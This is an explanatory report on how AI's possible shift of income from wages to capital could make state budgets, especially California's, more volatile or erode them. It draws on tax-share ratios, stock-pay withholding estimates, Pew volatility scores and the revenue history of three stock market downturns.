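# State and City Budgets When AI Moves Income from Wages to Capital

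## How state budgets depend on wages, stock pay and capital gains

American states pay for schools, health care, prisons and universities largely with taxes, and together they raise more from personal income tax than from any other tax. Some states, California above all, collect much of it from a small group of high earners, whose pay and investment gains rise and fall with share prices. If artificial intelligence (AI) moves income from wages to profits and share gains, revenue in these states could swing more widely from year to year, settle at a lower level, or both. Nearly every state has to balance its budget, so a fall in revenue soon leads to higher taxes or reduced services. Cities with their own progressive income tax, such as New York City, face the same risk.

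### What fills the general fund

A state's general fund is its main account, which takes in the taxes and fees that lawmakers have not earmarked for a particular use. *Fiscal Survey of States* (White, 2026), a twice-yearly survey for the National Association of State Budget Officers, put governors' proposed general fund spending at $1.36 trillion for fiscal 2027, the budget year that began in July 2026 in most states. Schools take 33.9 percent of general fund money and Medicaid, the health insurance programme for people on low incomes, takes 20 percent. Universities and colleges take 9.4 percent and prisons 5.6 percent. Much of states' other spending is federal money, and the general fund made up only 37.9 percent of their total spending in fiscal 2025, but it is the part that rises or falls with a state's own tax collections.

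According to White's figures, personal income taxes supply 44.3 percent of general fund revenue, sales taxes 29.6 percent and corporate income taxes 9.2 percent. Those are averages across very different states. *Tax Revenue Trends* (2026), a regularly updated tracker from the Pew Charitable Trusts, reports that 41 states have a broad personal income tax and nine do not.

States' dependence on income taxes is fairly new. In 1934 property and motor fuel taxes brought in over 42 percent of state tax revenue and income taxes 6.5 percent, according to Axios' *How Washington's tax system mirrors a century of change*, an analysis of census data. Individual income and general sales taxes now bring in about 65 percent, and property taxes less than 2 percent, though local governments still rely heavily on property taxes. Income tax revenue can fall when people lose their jobs or have a bad year in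 the market, but their houses stay on the tax roll.

### Wages, stock pay and gains

An income tax is progressive when its rate rises with income. Suppose a state charges 2 percent on the first $50,000 and 10 percent on everything above that. A teacher earning $50,000 owes $1,000. An executive earning $1 million makes 20 times as much as the teacher but owes 96 times as much tax, or $96,000.

The teacher's share reaches the state through withholding, the tax that an employer deducts from pay and sends to the state during the year. Here the school would send about $83 a month. Tax on investment gains doesn't follow this schedule. Much of it arrives around the April filing deadline, and state budget offices worry about how much will come in.

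Stock pay is company shares or options given as pay, and tax law usually treats it as wages once the employee gains ownership of the shares or exercises the option. An engineer who gains ownership of 1,000 shares at $150 each has $150,000 of taxable wages from them. If the share price halves before then, the taxable amount is $75,000, even though the engineer's job is the same.

A capital gain is the rise in an asset's value. If an investor buys shares for $10,000 and they rise to $50,000, the investor has an unrealised gain of $40,000. The state normally doesn't tax that gain until the investor realises it by selling the shares. Owners therefore choose the year in which the state collects the tax, and they tend to sell when the market is strong.

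The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits; the rest is the capital share. Stock pay has features of both, since it counts as wages but changes in value like an investment. A state's receipts from wage withholding can therefore jump in a stock market boom while most workers' pay hardly changes.

### Why states cannot borrow through a recession

A national government can borrow to cover revenue lost in a recession. States have much less room to do so because legal rules and bond markets both push them towards balanced budgets, according to the Council of State Governments' *Budgeting Compliance Evaluation*. Every state except Vermont has some kind of balanced-budget rule, according to the Tax Policy Center's *What are state balanced budget requirements and how do they work?*, but the rules vary widely in strength. In 2021, 45 states required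 the governor to propose a balanced budget, 44 required the legislature to pass one, 41 required the governor to sign one, and 35 required balance at the end of the year, with no deficit carried over. Twenty-nine states and the District of Columbia had all four requirements.

When a state budget becomes law, it is balanced against a revenue forecast. In Texas, the comptroller, the state's chief financial officer, must certify that expected revenue will cover the spending before the budget can take effect. If the forecast turns out to be 10 percent too high, the state must close the gap mid-year with whatever it can change quickly. White counted five states that cut spending during fiscal 2026 because revenue fell short, even though most states collected more than they had planned for that year.

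The rules usually cover only operating budgets, which pay the running costs of government. Capital projects are usually exempt, so a state can borrow to build a bridge but generally not to pay its teachers. Because the rules are based on cash, a state can also get around them by delaying the last payroll of June until July. It records a saving, but the next budget then starts with an extra payroll.

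Research associates strict budget rules with smaller deficits, lower borrowing costs and larger surpluses, some of which states can save. But in a recession, strict rules force states to cut spending or raise taxes while their economies are already shrinking. The Tax Policy Center cites a 1994 study of 45 states in which those with strong rules cut spending by $44 for every $100 of unexpected deficit, compared with $17 in states with weak rules. The gap between strict and lenient states widened after the 2008 recession. States also tend to cut services rather than raise taxes, which affects who bears the burden when revenue falls.

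### The argument in five steps

1. A few high earners pay much of the income tax. This is an accounting fact, which anyone can check against tax records. California's richest 1 percent pay nearly half of its personal income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025).

2. The incomes of those high earners move with share prices. This is history, a pattern from past booms and busts. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, the nonpartisan office that advises the state legislature on the budget, gives two causes for the state's unstable revenue in *Revenue Volatility and California's Reserve Policy* (2026): high earners' incomes respond more strongly to the economy and to asset markets, and progressive rates then concentrate the tax on exactly those incomes.

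3. AI may move income from wages to capital. This is a forecast. The economists Agrawal and Fox (2026), in *The Smarter State*, treat such a shift as one of the main ways in which AI will reach state and local budgets. They also expect most of the effects to resemble earlier ones, from online shopping and remote work for instance, and to leave the old trade-offs of state finance in place.

4. State revenue then becomes less stable, smaller, or both. This too is a forecast, and a shakier one, because it needs the shift to capital to happen and then needs a particular state's tax code to treat the shifted income in a particular way.

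5. Services and oversight suffer, because budgets must balance. The balancing is law; what gets cut is a forecast, with past recessions as the guide. California can borrow or shift costs only to a limited extent and for a short time, as the Legislative Analyst's Office explains in *Rethinking California's Reserve Policy* (2025), so once reserves run out the choice is between higher taxes and fewer core services. Where the general fund pays for the state offices that enforce rules on AI companies, those offices compete with schools and prisons for the same money.

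California's tax base would be a problem even without AI. Its income tax is already concentrated among relatively few taxpayers and tied to share prices, and the state must balance its budget, so a stock market crash from any cause would strain its finances. AI may increase the part of income that rises and falls with the stock market, and it is currently the main thing holding share prices up.

A state's income tax revenue can depend on the stock market even without steeply progressive rates. North Carolina taxes personal income at a single rate, yet its Office of State Budget and Management warned in the *Consensus Revenue Forecast* (2026) that growing dependence on stock market gains had raised the risk of a significant drop in income tax revenue, as it had in the late 1990s and the mid-2000s.

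The pandemic is decent evidence that tax revenue would not necessarily collapse if AI took many jobs. Nearly 3 million Californians lost their jobs within weeks in the spring of 2020, and the governor's administration built the state budget around a $54 billion budget problem. *From Pandemic to AI Boom* (2026), by the Legislative Analyst's Office, reports that by November, collections from the three largest taxes were running 22 percent ahead of the budget's assumptions. Unemployment had peaked at 16 percent, but the losses fell mostly on people earning less than $20 an hour, who pay little income tax. Employment among people earning more than $60 an hour had already returned to its earlier level, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, ended the year 15 percent above its February mark.

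So in a state like California, lost revenue depends far more on whose jobs are lost than on how many. If AI replaces call-centre staff, the state's income tax revenue may barely change, even if those workers fare badly. If it replaces well-paid lawyers and engineers, the state loses tax from some of the people who pay the most, and much then depends on where the money that used to pay them goes and whether the state can tax it there. The experience of 2020 is a limited guide, though, because federal aid and very low interest rates supported incomes and share prices in the recovery, and a wave of job losses from AI might come without either.

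### Swinging revenue and sinking revenue

A state can have two different revenue problems. Revenue volatility is how widely collections swing around their trend from year to year. Base erosion is a lasting fall in the income that a tax can reach. The invented figures below show one state with each problem. Both states spend 100 a year, adjusted for inflation. State A has a rainy day fund, a reserve that a government fills in good years and draws on in bad ones, which starts empty.

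| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A: revenue | 104 | 106 | 110 | 90 | 92 | 106 | 112 | 88 | 92 | 100 |
| State A: reserve at year's end | 4 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| State B: revenue | 100 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 82 |
| State B: shortfall in the year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 |

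State A loses 18 percent of its revenue between years 3 and 4. State B loses the same 18 percent over nine years, with no sharp drop in any one year. Yet State A collects 1,000 over the decade, exactly what it spends, and a reserve that never exceeds 20 covers both of its slumps without cuts. State B collects only 910. If it had started with a reserve of 20, the money would have run out at the end of year 5, leaving a gap of 10 in year 6 and larger gaps after that. State B has a structural deficit, a gap between continuing revenue and continuing spending that remains in good years. Saving can only delay the changes it will have to make to its taxes or services.

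In year 5 both states collect 92. An analyst who sees only that year cannot tell which state it is, and would need to know before recommending anything.

Longer records help only partly. Pew compares each state's inflation-adjusted collections with a straight line fitted to the previous 15 years. By this measure, total state tax revenue was 15 percent above trend at its peak in 2022 and 2.2 percent below in the last quarter of 2025. The method is good at catching a swing like State A's, but it can miss slow erosion because the erosion also lowers the trend line. A straight line fitted to State B's ten years passes through every point, so the measured gap in year 10 is zero. Pew's figures also include the effects of deliberate tax changes. Iowa was 16.5 percent below trend in late 2025 after cutting its taxes, and anyone looking for an AI effect in state revenue would first have to remove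 the effects of such cuts.

California, where people worry most about these budget effects, has so far gained from the AI boom. Its income tax collections grew at double the historical norm over the last three fiscal years. In *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office attributes this growth to investment gains and stock pay among high earners, though it still expects deficits. The office's estimates in *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) show personal income tax revenue rising 16 percent, from $131.3 billion in 2024-25 to $152.4 billion in 2025-26. California is large enough that its growth also made the national totals look stronger, and Pew saw similar forces in other states that rely heavily on capital gains, bonuses and high incomes.

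Those numbers show no sign of a shrinking tax base. The state has a structural deficit, but much of it comes from permanent spending added in recent budgets, which the Legislative Analyst's Office expected to cost about $25 billion a year by 2025-26. For now California resembles State A in year 3 or year 7, but a state whose tax base was eroding during a boom would look much the same until share prices fell.

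## Measuring a state's dependence on a few high earners

An analyst can estimate how much a state's revenue depends on share prices before they fall, mostly from three ratios: the share of revenue that comes from income tax, the share of income tax paid by the richest 1 percent, and the share of withholding that comes from stock pay. A score for past revenue swings allows comparison between states, and an estimate of how many jobs AI could replace gives a rough view of the future.

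### Income tax as a share of revenue

This ratio is personal income tax divided by total tax revenue, and it depends on which taxes the total includes. California's personal income tax tends to make up slightly more than half of all the taxes the state collects, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Tax Revenue Volatility* (2026). Its share of the general fund, which leaves out earmarked taxes, is higher.

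Income tax makes up roughly 62 percent of California's forecast general fund revenue for the three budget years from 2024-25 to 2026-27, well above the average for all states. In May 2026 the State of California's *Revenue Estimates* raised the general fund forecast for those years by $16.8 billion, or 2.5 percent, which implies a new total of about $690 billion. The Legislative Analyst's Office put income tax over the same years at about $430 billion.

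If income shifts from wages to profits, a state's reliance on corporate income tax matters alongside its dependence on high earners. Corporate income tax rose from 4.9 percent of all state tax revenue in fiscal 2020 to 11.3 percent in fiscal 2024, according to Pew. In Massachusetts and New Jersey, its share has averaged at least 10 percent over the past decade.

### The top 1 percent's share of income tax

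Analysts can measure this dependence as the share of all personal income tax paid by the top 1 percent of filers by income. In California that share is typically between 40 and 50 percent, according to Winegarden (2026) in *Stock Market Volatility Is a Growing Threat to California's Upcoming Budget*. Winegarden considers the state's income tax "excessively progressive" and writes for the Pacific Research Institute, a free-market think tank. The governor's office is on the other side of that argument but describes the same weakness. In the State of California's *Governor's Budget Summary — 2026-27*, it names falling share and asset prices as the main risk to the budget because they hit high earners hardest.

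The top 1 percent is about 175,000 taxpayers, according to the Pacific Research Institute's *Spending Watch*. With income tax at $152.4 billion in 2025-26, they pay on average between $350,000 and $435,000 each.

Multiplying the two ratios gives the share of general fund revenue that comes from the top 1 percent. If income tax is 62 percent of the fund and the top 1 percent pay 40 to 50 percent of that tax, they supply 25 to 31 percent of the fund's revenue. If their tax bills fell by a fifth while everyone else's stayed the same, the fund would lose 5 to 6 percent of its revenue, or $11 billion to $14 billion a year.

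The top 1 percent's share rises in a boom, when high earners' incomes grow fastest, so a single good year exaggerates a state's dependence on them, and an average over several years is safer. The people in the top 1 percent also change. For example, a founder who sells a company may be in the group for only one year.

The risk from a high share depends on how much of the top earners' income follows the market. If California's top 1 percent all lived on steady salaries, the state could collect half of its income tax from them and still forecast it fairly well. In the May 2026 forecast, income tax accounted for $15.7 billion of the $16.8 billion upgrade, mostly because investors realised far more capital gains in 2025 than the state had expected.

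### Stock pay's share of withholding

Stock pay is harder to identify than capital gains because states receive the tax on it together with the tax on ordinary wages. Many technology companies grant restricted stock units, which turn into shares in monthly or quarterly instalments, and the employer usually sells some of the shares to pay the tax. A change in the share price therefore affects state tax revenue within months.

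The ratio is the income tax withheld on stock pay at a chosen list of companies, divided by all income tax withholding. The Legislative Analyst's Office first published an estimate in November 2023, at 6 percent. The figure was about 10 percent for 2025, and the latest estimate, posted on the office's *California Economy and Taxes* page on 2 December 2026, is about 13 percent, or roughly $14 billion a year. That estimate covers ten large technology companies, whose stock pay produced nearly 40 percent of the growth in withholding so far in 2026.

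According to CalMatters' *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom*, the 2025 estimate covered 12 companies: Apple, Google, Nvidia, Broadcom, Meta, Intel, Cisco, AMD, Intuit, PayPal, Applied Materials and Qualcomm. So the rise to 13 percent did not come from counting more firms.

These are estimates, because the Legislative Analyst's Office starts from the companies' financial reports and has to assume how many of their staff live in California and how the tax divides between the state and federal governments. For example, a hypothetical company might report $12 billion of tax on its staff's shares. If half of its staff live in California and the state gets a fifth of the tax on their shares, California receives $1.2 billion. If only 40 percent live there, it receives $960 million, a fifth less.

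Withholding makes up about 70 percent of California's income tax, so 13 percent of withholding is about 9 percent of income tax and 6 percent of the general fund. If the ten companies' share prices halved, the state would lose about $7 billion a year.

The true dependence on share prices is probably larger. In late 2025 the office found that the rest of withholding was growing by about 8 percent a year, while employment was flat and total pay was rising by only 2 percent. It could not explain the difference but suspected the stock market was the cause. In the last quarter of 2022, after share prices had fallen, withholding was nearly $3 billion lower than a year earlier, and stock units accounted for only a small part of the drop.

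The 13 percent also leaves out Anthropic, an AI company that has just listed its shares. The listing brought the state about $1 billion of one-time withholding in November 2026, nearly a tenth of all withholding that month. Total withholding was 42 percent higher than a year earlier, but without the listing and a shift in holiday timing it would have grown by about 8 percent. A forecast based on the raw November figure would badly overstate the trend.

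Other states would need their own list of companies. In New York the obvious candidates are banks and their bonuses.

### Pew's volatility score

The ratios describe one state at one moment. To compare states over time, Pew calculates a volatility score in four steps. The score is the standard deviation of yearly growth in tax revenue, or how far growth typically is from its average, after removing the effect of changes in tax law.

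1. It takes census figures for each state's tax collections and calculates the percentage change from each year to the next.
2. It removes the effect of tax changes. States' legislative fiscal offices estimate what each change will raise or cost, and the National Conference of State Legislatures publishes the estimates. Pew turns each one into a percentage of the previous year's revenue and subtracts it. If a sales tax cut should have lowered collections by 5 percent and they fell by only 3 percent, Pew records growth of 2 percent.
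3. It looks for extreme values. Out of about 3,500 figures it flagged 34, and it dropped the 12 for which it found evidence of an error or a tax change missing from the records.
4. It calculates the standard deviation over the latest five years and the latest 15.

The hypothetical state below cut its taxes in year 4, and its fiscal office expected the cut to lower revenue by 4 percent. All figures are percentages except those in the last column.

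| Year | Growth in revenue | Expected effect of tax changes | Adjusted growth | Distance from average | Distance squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 | 13 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | −9 | −4 | −5 | −9 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −3 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The six adjusted growth rates add up to 24, so their average is 4. The squared distances from that average add up to 180. Dividing by five, one fewer than the number of years, as is usual with so few figures, gives 36. The state's score is the square root, 6. (Dividing by six instead would give a score of 5.5.) Without the adjustment in year 4, the score would be 7.3, overstating how unstable the economy had made the state's revenue.

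For all states together, the score was 6.4 over the 15 years to fiscal 2024 and 10.3 over the last five. California's five-year score was 25.5, behind only Alaska's 88.7 and New Mexico's 29.8. Kentucky, which taxes all personal income at one rate, scored 5.2, and South Dakota, which has no personal income tax, scored 5. New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey all scored between Wisconsin's 5.3 and California's 25.5.

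California's 15-year score must be between 14.2 and 14.8. The upper limit is Wyoming's score, the fourth highest, because California's is lower. The lower limit follows from Oregon's five-year score, which exceeded its 15-year score by 79 percent, the largest such gap of any state.

The five-year scores need careful reading because they cover only five growth rates, several of which the pandemic distorted. States moved their 2020 filing deadline from April to July, which pushed tax payments from one budget year into the next, and Pew's adjustment for tax laws may not correct for such delays. Oregon's score reflects its "kicker" law, which returns unexpectedly high revenue to taxpayers and helped cut the state's income tax collections by 27.6 percent in fiscal 2024. The scores also end in mid-2024, so they leave out California's large revenue gains since then.

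A larger weakness for judging the effects of AI is that Pew's score measures swings in growth, so, like Pew's trend line, it can miss a steady decline. Of the two invented states in the previous section, State A, which has large swings, would score about 12. State B, which declines slowly, would score about 0.1 and look like the safest state in the country.

### Oil states and progressive taxes

Pew's scores for each kind of tax, across all the states that rely on it, suggest that progressive income taxes don't fully explain unstable revenue, though people often blame them for it.

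| Tax | Score over 15 years | Score over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| General sales tax | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| Personal income tax | 10.1 | 16.9 |
| Corporate income tax | 24.5 | 39.2 |
| Severance tax | 37.8 | 58.1 |

States charge severance taxes on the oil, gas and minerals that companies extract, and collections follow world energy prices. The four states with the highest 15-year scores all depend on these taxes: Alaska (55.5), North Dakota (20.4), New Mexico (20) and Wyoming (14.8). Alaska and Wyoming have no personal income tax, so a state's revenue can be unstable without a progressive one.

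A tax's effect on the volatility of total revenue depends equally on its share of that revenue and on how much it swings. Wyoming gets 30.5 percent of its tax revenue from severance taxes. If those taxes had the national volatility score of 37.8, they alone would move total revenue growth by about 11.5 points in a typical year. Texas is the largest oil-producing state, but severance taxes supply only 8.5 percent of its revenue, so the same calculation gives about 3 points, and Texas ranks in the middle of the states for volatility. An income tax that supplied half of a state's revenue and swung by the national average would add about 5 points. California's income tax must swing much more than average to produce the state's total volatility.

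A progressive income tax does not by itself make revenue unstable. Wisconsin has graduated rates, yet its five-year volatility score of 5.3 is almost the same as that of Kentucky, which has a flat tax. Pew attributes this to both states' income taxes depending less on capital gains and high earners than those of more volatile states.

Steep tax rates matter mainly where many high earners get much of their income from capital gains and stock pay. California's budget depends on stock prices much as Wyoming's depends on energy prices, and neither state can control those prices.

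### How exposed a state's wages are to AI

None of these measures accounts for what AI might do to jobs. Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University's Fletcher School, tries to do so in *Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* (2026), with an index that ranks states by the share of jobs that AI could displace in the next two to five years.

For each state, the index multiplies the number of workers in each occupation by the share of those jobs predicted to be lost, adds the results and divides by the total number of workers covered. The predicted loss for computer programmers is 55 percent. If the figure for care workers were 2 percent, a state with 1,000 programmers and 9,000 care workers would lose 550 programming jobs and 180 care jobs, or 7.3 percent of the total.

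Massachusetts is the most exposed state. It would lose about 7.35 percent of its jobs, more than 260,000, according to the Pioneer Institute's *AI Job Displacement and Employer Hesitancy*. Virginia, Maryland and Colorado are also near the top. One of Digital Planet's lists of the five most exposed states includes New York, while another includes Washington instead. California, Texas, New York, Florida and Illinois would lose the most jobs, together about four in ten of the national total. Wyoming, Mississippi and Louisiana would lose the smallest share of their jobs.

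The central estimate is that the country would lose 9.3 million of its 151 million jobs, or about 6 percent, and 7.5 percent of wage income. The threatened jobs therefore pay somewhat more than average, so losing them would reduce income tax more than losing the same number of average jobs. Finance and insurance, however, would lose 16.5 percent of jobs but only 14.6 percent of income, because the losses would fall mostly on clerical and junior staff. A state whose banks replaced their clerks and kept their traders would lose much less income tax than its place in the index implies.

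The index has other limits as a guide to revenue. Digital Planet assumes that the most vulnerable tasks are already 25 percent automated by AI, then moves every task forward along the same S-shaped curve, so that a task now 1 percent automated becomes 60 percent automated. Its methodology does not set how many years this movement takes, so the two-to-five-year horizon is a judgement. The estimate of lost jobs ranges from 2.7 million to 19.5 million, depending on how fast companies adopt AI.

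The index also leaves out any new jobs that AI creates, and it applies the same loss rate to an occupation in every state. For state revenue, the most important limitation is that it values each lost job at the occupation's median wage. This is sensible for a typical worker but understates the income of the engineers with large stock awards who pay much of California's income tax.

Digital Planet expects San Jose, at the centre of Silicon Valley, to lose a larger share of its jobs to AI than any other major metropolitan area. *Measuring U.S. Workers' Capacity to Adapt to AI-Driven Job Displacement* puts San Jose among the least vulnerable, because the paper counts only workers who are both at high risk and poorly placed to adapt. They make up 2.4 percent of San Jose's workforce, against a national average of 3.9 percent. The second approach is probably the better guide to hardship, but neither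 is enough to measure the risk to revenue, because the state loses money even when an engineer quickly finds another job if the new job comes without stock pay.

So far there is little sign of the losses that Digital Planet projects. California Policy Lab's *Tracking AI Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (2026) found no evidence of a statewide rise in unemployment claims from workers in AI-exposed occupations through May 2026.

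### Four states compared

The table compares California with a flat-tax state, a state that relies mainly on sales tax and a state that relies largely on minerals. California and Wyoming have almost the same volatility score over 15 years, but AI threatens a much larger part of California's revenue. A dash marks a figure that an analyst would have to calculate from the state's own tax records.

| Measure | California | Kentucky | South Dakota | Wyoming |
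|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax, share of state tax revenue | Slightly over half | Large, alongside sales tax | None | None |
| Top 1 percent's share of income tax | 40 to 50 percent | – | No income tax | No income tax |
| Technology stock pay, share of withholding | About 13 percent | – | No income tax | No income tax |
| Pew score, 15 years | 14.2 to 14.8 | 4 to 5.2 | 4 to 5 | 14.8 |
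| Pew score, 5 years | 25.5 | 5.2 | 5 | 14.8 to 25.5 |
| Digital Planet index | Among the five largest losses by number of jobs | Not among the highest or lowest | Among the smallest losses by number of jobs | Among the three lowest by share of jobs |

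## What the dot-com, 2008 and 2022 downturns did to state revenue

Share prices have gone through three prolonged slumps since 2000, following the internet share boom of the late 1990s, the housing boom of the mid-2000s and the surge in share prices during the pandemic. Each time, California's income tax revenue fell by about a quarter. Share prices also fell steeply in early 2020, but they recovered within months and income tax revenue kept rising. The three slumps are the best guide to what a slump in AI shares would do to a state that depends on high earners, but a much weaker guide to what would happen if AI replaced those high earners' jobs.

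### Three downturns compared

The income tax figures below come from the State of California's *Comparative Yield of State Taxes, 1970-71 Through 2026-27* and are for budget years, which run from July to June. Realised gains are for calendar years. Share prices are the S&P 500's highest and lowest closing levels. No figures are adjusted for inflation.

| | Dot-com | 2008 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
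| Fall in share prices | 49 percent (March 2000 to October 2002) | 57 percent (October 2007 to March 2009) | 25 percent (January to October 2022) |
| California's realised gains | $117.6bn (2000) to $35.5bn (2002) | $132.0bn (2007) to $28.8bn (2009) | $349bn (2021) to $131bn (2023) |
| Fall in realised gains | 72 percent | 78 percent | 63 percent |
| Gains relative to personal income | 10.4 to 2.8 percent | 8.4 to 1.9 percent | 11.6 to 4.1 percent |
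| Income tax revenue | $44.6bn (2000-01) to $32.7bn (2002-03) | $55.7bn (2007-08) to $44.4bn (2008-09) | $142.1bn (2021-22) to $103.5bn (2022-23) |
| Fall in income tax revenue | 27 percent | 20 percent | 27 percent |
| Time from share price peak to first budget year of lower income tax | 15 months | 9 months | 6 months |
| Years for income tax to pass its old peak | 5 (2005-06) | 5 (2012-13) | 4 (2025-26) |
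| Years for gains to pass their old peak | About 6 | 10 | Not yet by 2025 |

The State of California now estimates that capital gains fell 72 percent in the dot-com downturn, though the older dollar amounts in the table work out to a 70 percent fall.

California's income tax revenue would have fallen by more than 20 percent after 2008 if the state had not raised taxes. It increased income tax rates by a quarter of a percentage point for 2009 and 2010 and reduced a tax credit for dependants. The state expected these changes to bring in $4.15 billion in 2009-10. Without that money, income tax revenue would have reached its low that year at about $41.5 billion, 26 percent below the peak.

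The 2022 figures are distorted in a different way. Since 2021, owners of partnerships and similar businesses have been able to pay some of their state tax through the business and claim a credit on their personal tax return. This moved $18.3 billion from the personal income tax to the corporation tax in 2021-22 and $14.8 billion in 2022-23. Adding those amounts back to the personal income tax gives a fall from $160.4 billion to $118.3 billion, which is also 26 percent.

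So income tax revenue fell by about the same percentage after a 25 percent fall in share prices as after a 57 percent fall. One reason is that gains were very large in 2021, so they had further to fall. Another is that a gain falls by a larger percentage than the share price does. An investor who bought shares for $60 has a $40 gain when they trade at $100. If the price falls 25 percent, to $75, the gain falls 63 percent, to $15. Investors also tend to put off selling when prices are low.

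This makes revenue losses hard to predict from the market alone. In *The California State Budget and Revenue Volatility*, Rauh and Ludwig fitted a statistical model to data from 1958 to 2020. It implies that a 20 percent fall in share prices combined with a mild recession would cut California's income tax revenue by about 14 percent. They warned that the model tends to understate losses in bad years, and in 2022-23 the revenue fell by almost twice as much without a recession.

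The State of California estimates that Californians realised $287 billion of capital gains in 2025, second only to the $349 billion of 2021. Gains equalled 8 percent of personal income (which does not itself include capital gains), a level reached only in the three earlier booms. The state's forecast assumes that gains will fall to $250 billion in 2026 and $247 billion in 2027. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports that state analysts warn deficits could reach $35 billion a year by 2028-29 if the boom ends abruptly in 2027. Three booms are too few to show that a crash must follow, but gains did not decline gradually after any of them.

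### How long a fall in shares takes to reach the budget

Much of the delay arises because gains are counted by calendar year and state revenue by budget year. In California's figures for 2006 to 2013, the tax on gains in each budget year is about 70 percent of the tax from the calendar year in which the budget year began, plus 30 percent of the tax from the next calendar year. For 2007-08, 70 percent of $10.9 billion plus 30 percent of $4.6 billion gives the $9 billion that the state recorded.

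Tax on capital gains fell by 58 percent between calendar years 2007 and 2008, but the 2007-08 budget received only a tenth less of it than the year before. Most of the drop came in 2008-09, when revenue from the tax fell from $9 billion to $3.9 billion. When the market starts to fall around New Year, most of the lost revenue comes out of the next fiscal year's budget.

The dot-com delay was longer because shares peaked in March 2000 and many investors sold that year while prices were still high. Realised gains for 2000 were a record, and the state's income tax revenue kept rising until June 2001. Those investors had fewer gains left to realise in 2001.

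Withholding on stock pay reacts faster. In August 2022, seven months after the market peaked, total withholding was $450 million, or 6.1 percent, lower than a year earlier, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. But withholding can also be misleading. Weintraub's *California dot.com boom went bust* describes a surge in withholding in the winter of 1992, when California was deep in recession. The state's chief economist, Ted Gibson, at first thought the economy was recovering. The money came from one man, Disney's chairman Michael Eisner, who had sold stock options worth $126 million before an expected federal tax increase.

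### The dot-com boom and its commitments

Californians realised $20.3 billion of capital gains in 1995 and $118 billion in 2000, according to the Federation of Tax Administrators' *Capital Gains, Now You See Them*. Stock options, which give employees the right to buy shares at a fixed price, grew as well. An option to buy a share at $50 yields $50 of taxable pay when the share trades at $100 and nothing if it falls to $50, whereas one of today's restricted stock units would still yield $50. Stock pay in the dot-com years was therefore probably even more sensitive to share prices than it is now.

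The California Budget Project (2001) noted that stock options accounted for a quarter to a half of yearly wage growth from 1998 to 2000. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *State Budget*, tax on capital gains and stock options made up nearly 23 percent of California's general fund revenue in 2000-01, or roughly $17 billion. Income from capital gains and options fell by more than 65 percent in 2001. If the tax fell in proportion, the state lost about $11 billion, nearly all of the $11.6 billion drop in income tax in 2001-02. Sales tax revenue fell only 2 percent that year, and property tax revenue kept growing.

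By then the state had made promises that depended on the money continuing. General fund spending had grown by an average of 8.9 percent a year in the later 1990s. Lawmakers had also cut the yearly vehicle tax, which goes to cities and counties, and used the general fund to replace the lost revenue. The owner of a $20,000 car, who would once have owed $400, paid $300 in 1999 and $130 from July 2001, with the general fund covering the other $270. The deepest cut became the standard rate at the start of the budget year in which revenue fell.

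In 1999 the legislature made a longer commitment by passing Senate Bill 400, which raised pensions for state workers, including for years they had already worked. Highway patrol officers could retire at 50 with 3 percent of their final pay for each year of service, or 90 percent after 30 years. The state's main pension fund expected its investment returns to cover the cost. When share prices fell, those returns fell too, and the state had to pay more into the fund while its tax revenue was shrinking. A crash can cause both problems in any state whose income tax depends on the stock market and whose pension fund owns shares.

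Gibson, the former chief economist, later told the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002) that "everyone thought they had found a magic money machine". Jean Ross, who ran the California Budget Project, doubted that anyone could have planned for such a drop.

### How the deficits grew after 2000

California's 2001-02 budget assumed revenue would fall by about 3.7 percent, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2001) reported that November. Receipts from May to September were already $1 billion short, and most of the weakness came before the attacks of 11 September. A few weeks later the office projected a fall of 12.1 percent, the largest since the Second World War.

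Even then the governor's administration was too optimistic. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *The 2002-03 Budget Bill* that the administration expected income from capital gains and stock options to fall by 47 percent in 2001, from a peak of just under $200 billion. The 65 percent fall left that income about $36 billion below the forecast. At a tax rate of about 9 percent, the state would receive about $3.2 billion less than the governor was counting on.

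Spending cuts covered less than half of the $12.5 billion shortfall in the governor's January 2002 plan. Much of the rest came from borrowing or delay, including $2.4 billion borrowed against future tobacco settlement payments. Another $879 million came from the two large public pension funds, listed as a combination of deferred payments and benefit improvements. The Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the plan would leave a gap of about $7 billion in each of the next two years. This structural deficit came from continuing commitments that lawmakers had made on the basis of temporary revenue.

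By the time the budget became law, the gap had reached $23.6 billion. The California Budget Project (now the California Budget & Policy Center) attributed it mainly to lost tax revenue from stock options and capital gains. Programme cuts closed about a third of the gap. The state also borrowed $4.5 billion against the tobacco payments, took $2 billion in other loans, and raised $2.4 billion by suspending some tax breaks.

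In June 2003 California restored the full vehicle tax, and that October voters removed Governor Gray Davis from office. His successor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, reinstated the tax cut on 17 November. In 2004 voters approved bonds to cover the accumulated deficit and, at the same election, barred the state from borrowing that way again. The bonds added $14.6 billion to the budgets of 2002-03, 2003-04 and 2007-08. The state used a quarter-cent of sales tax to repay them until the end of 2015, seven years after the 2008 crash.

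### Massachusetts and the rest of the country

Massachusetts went through the same bust with a flatter tax that applied a single rate to most income. Its high earners worked more in finance than in technology. MassINC (2008), a Boston research group, calculated that the state lost $1 billion of capital gains revenue in 2002 and another $300 million of income tax because financial firms paid smaller bonuses. The combined loss was roughly $200 per resident, compared with about $335 in California the year before.

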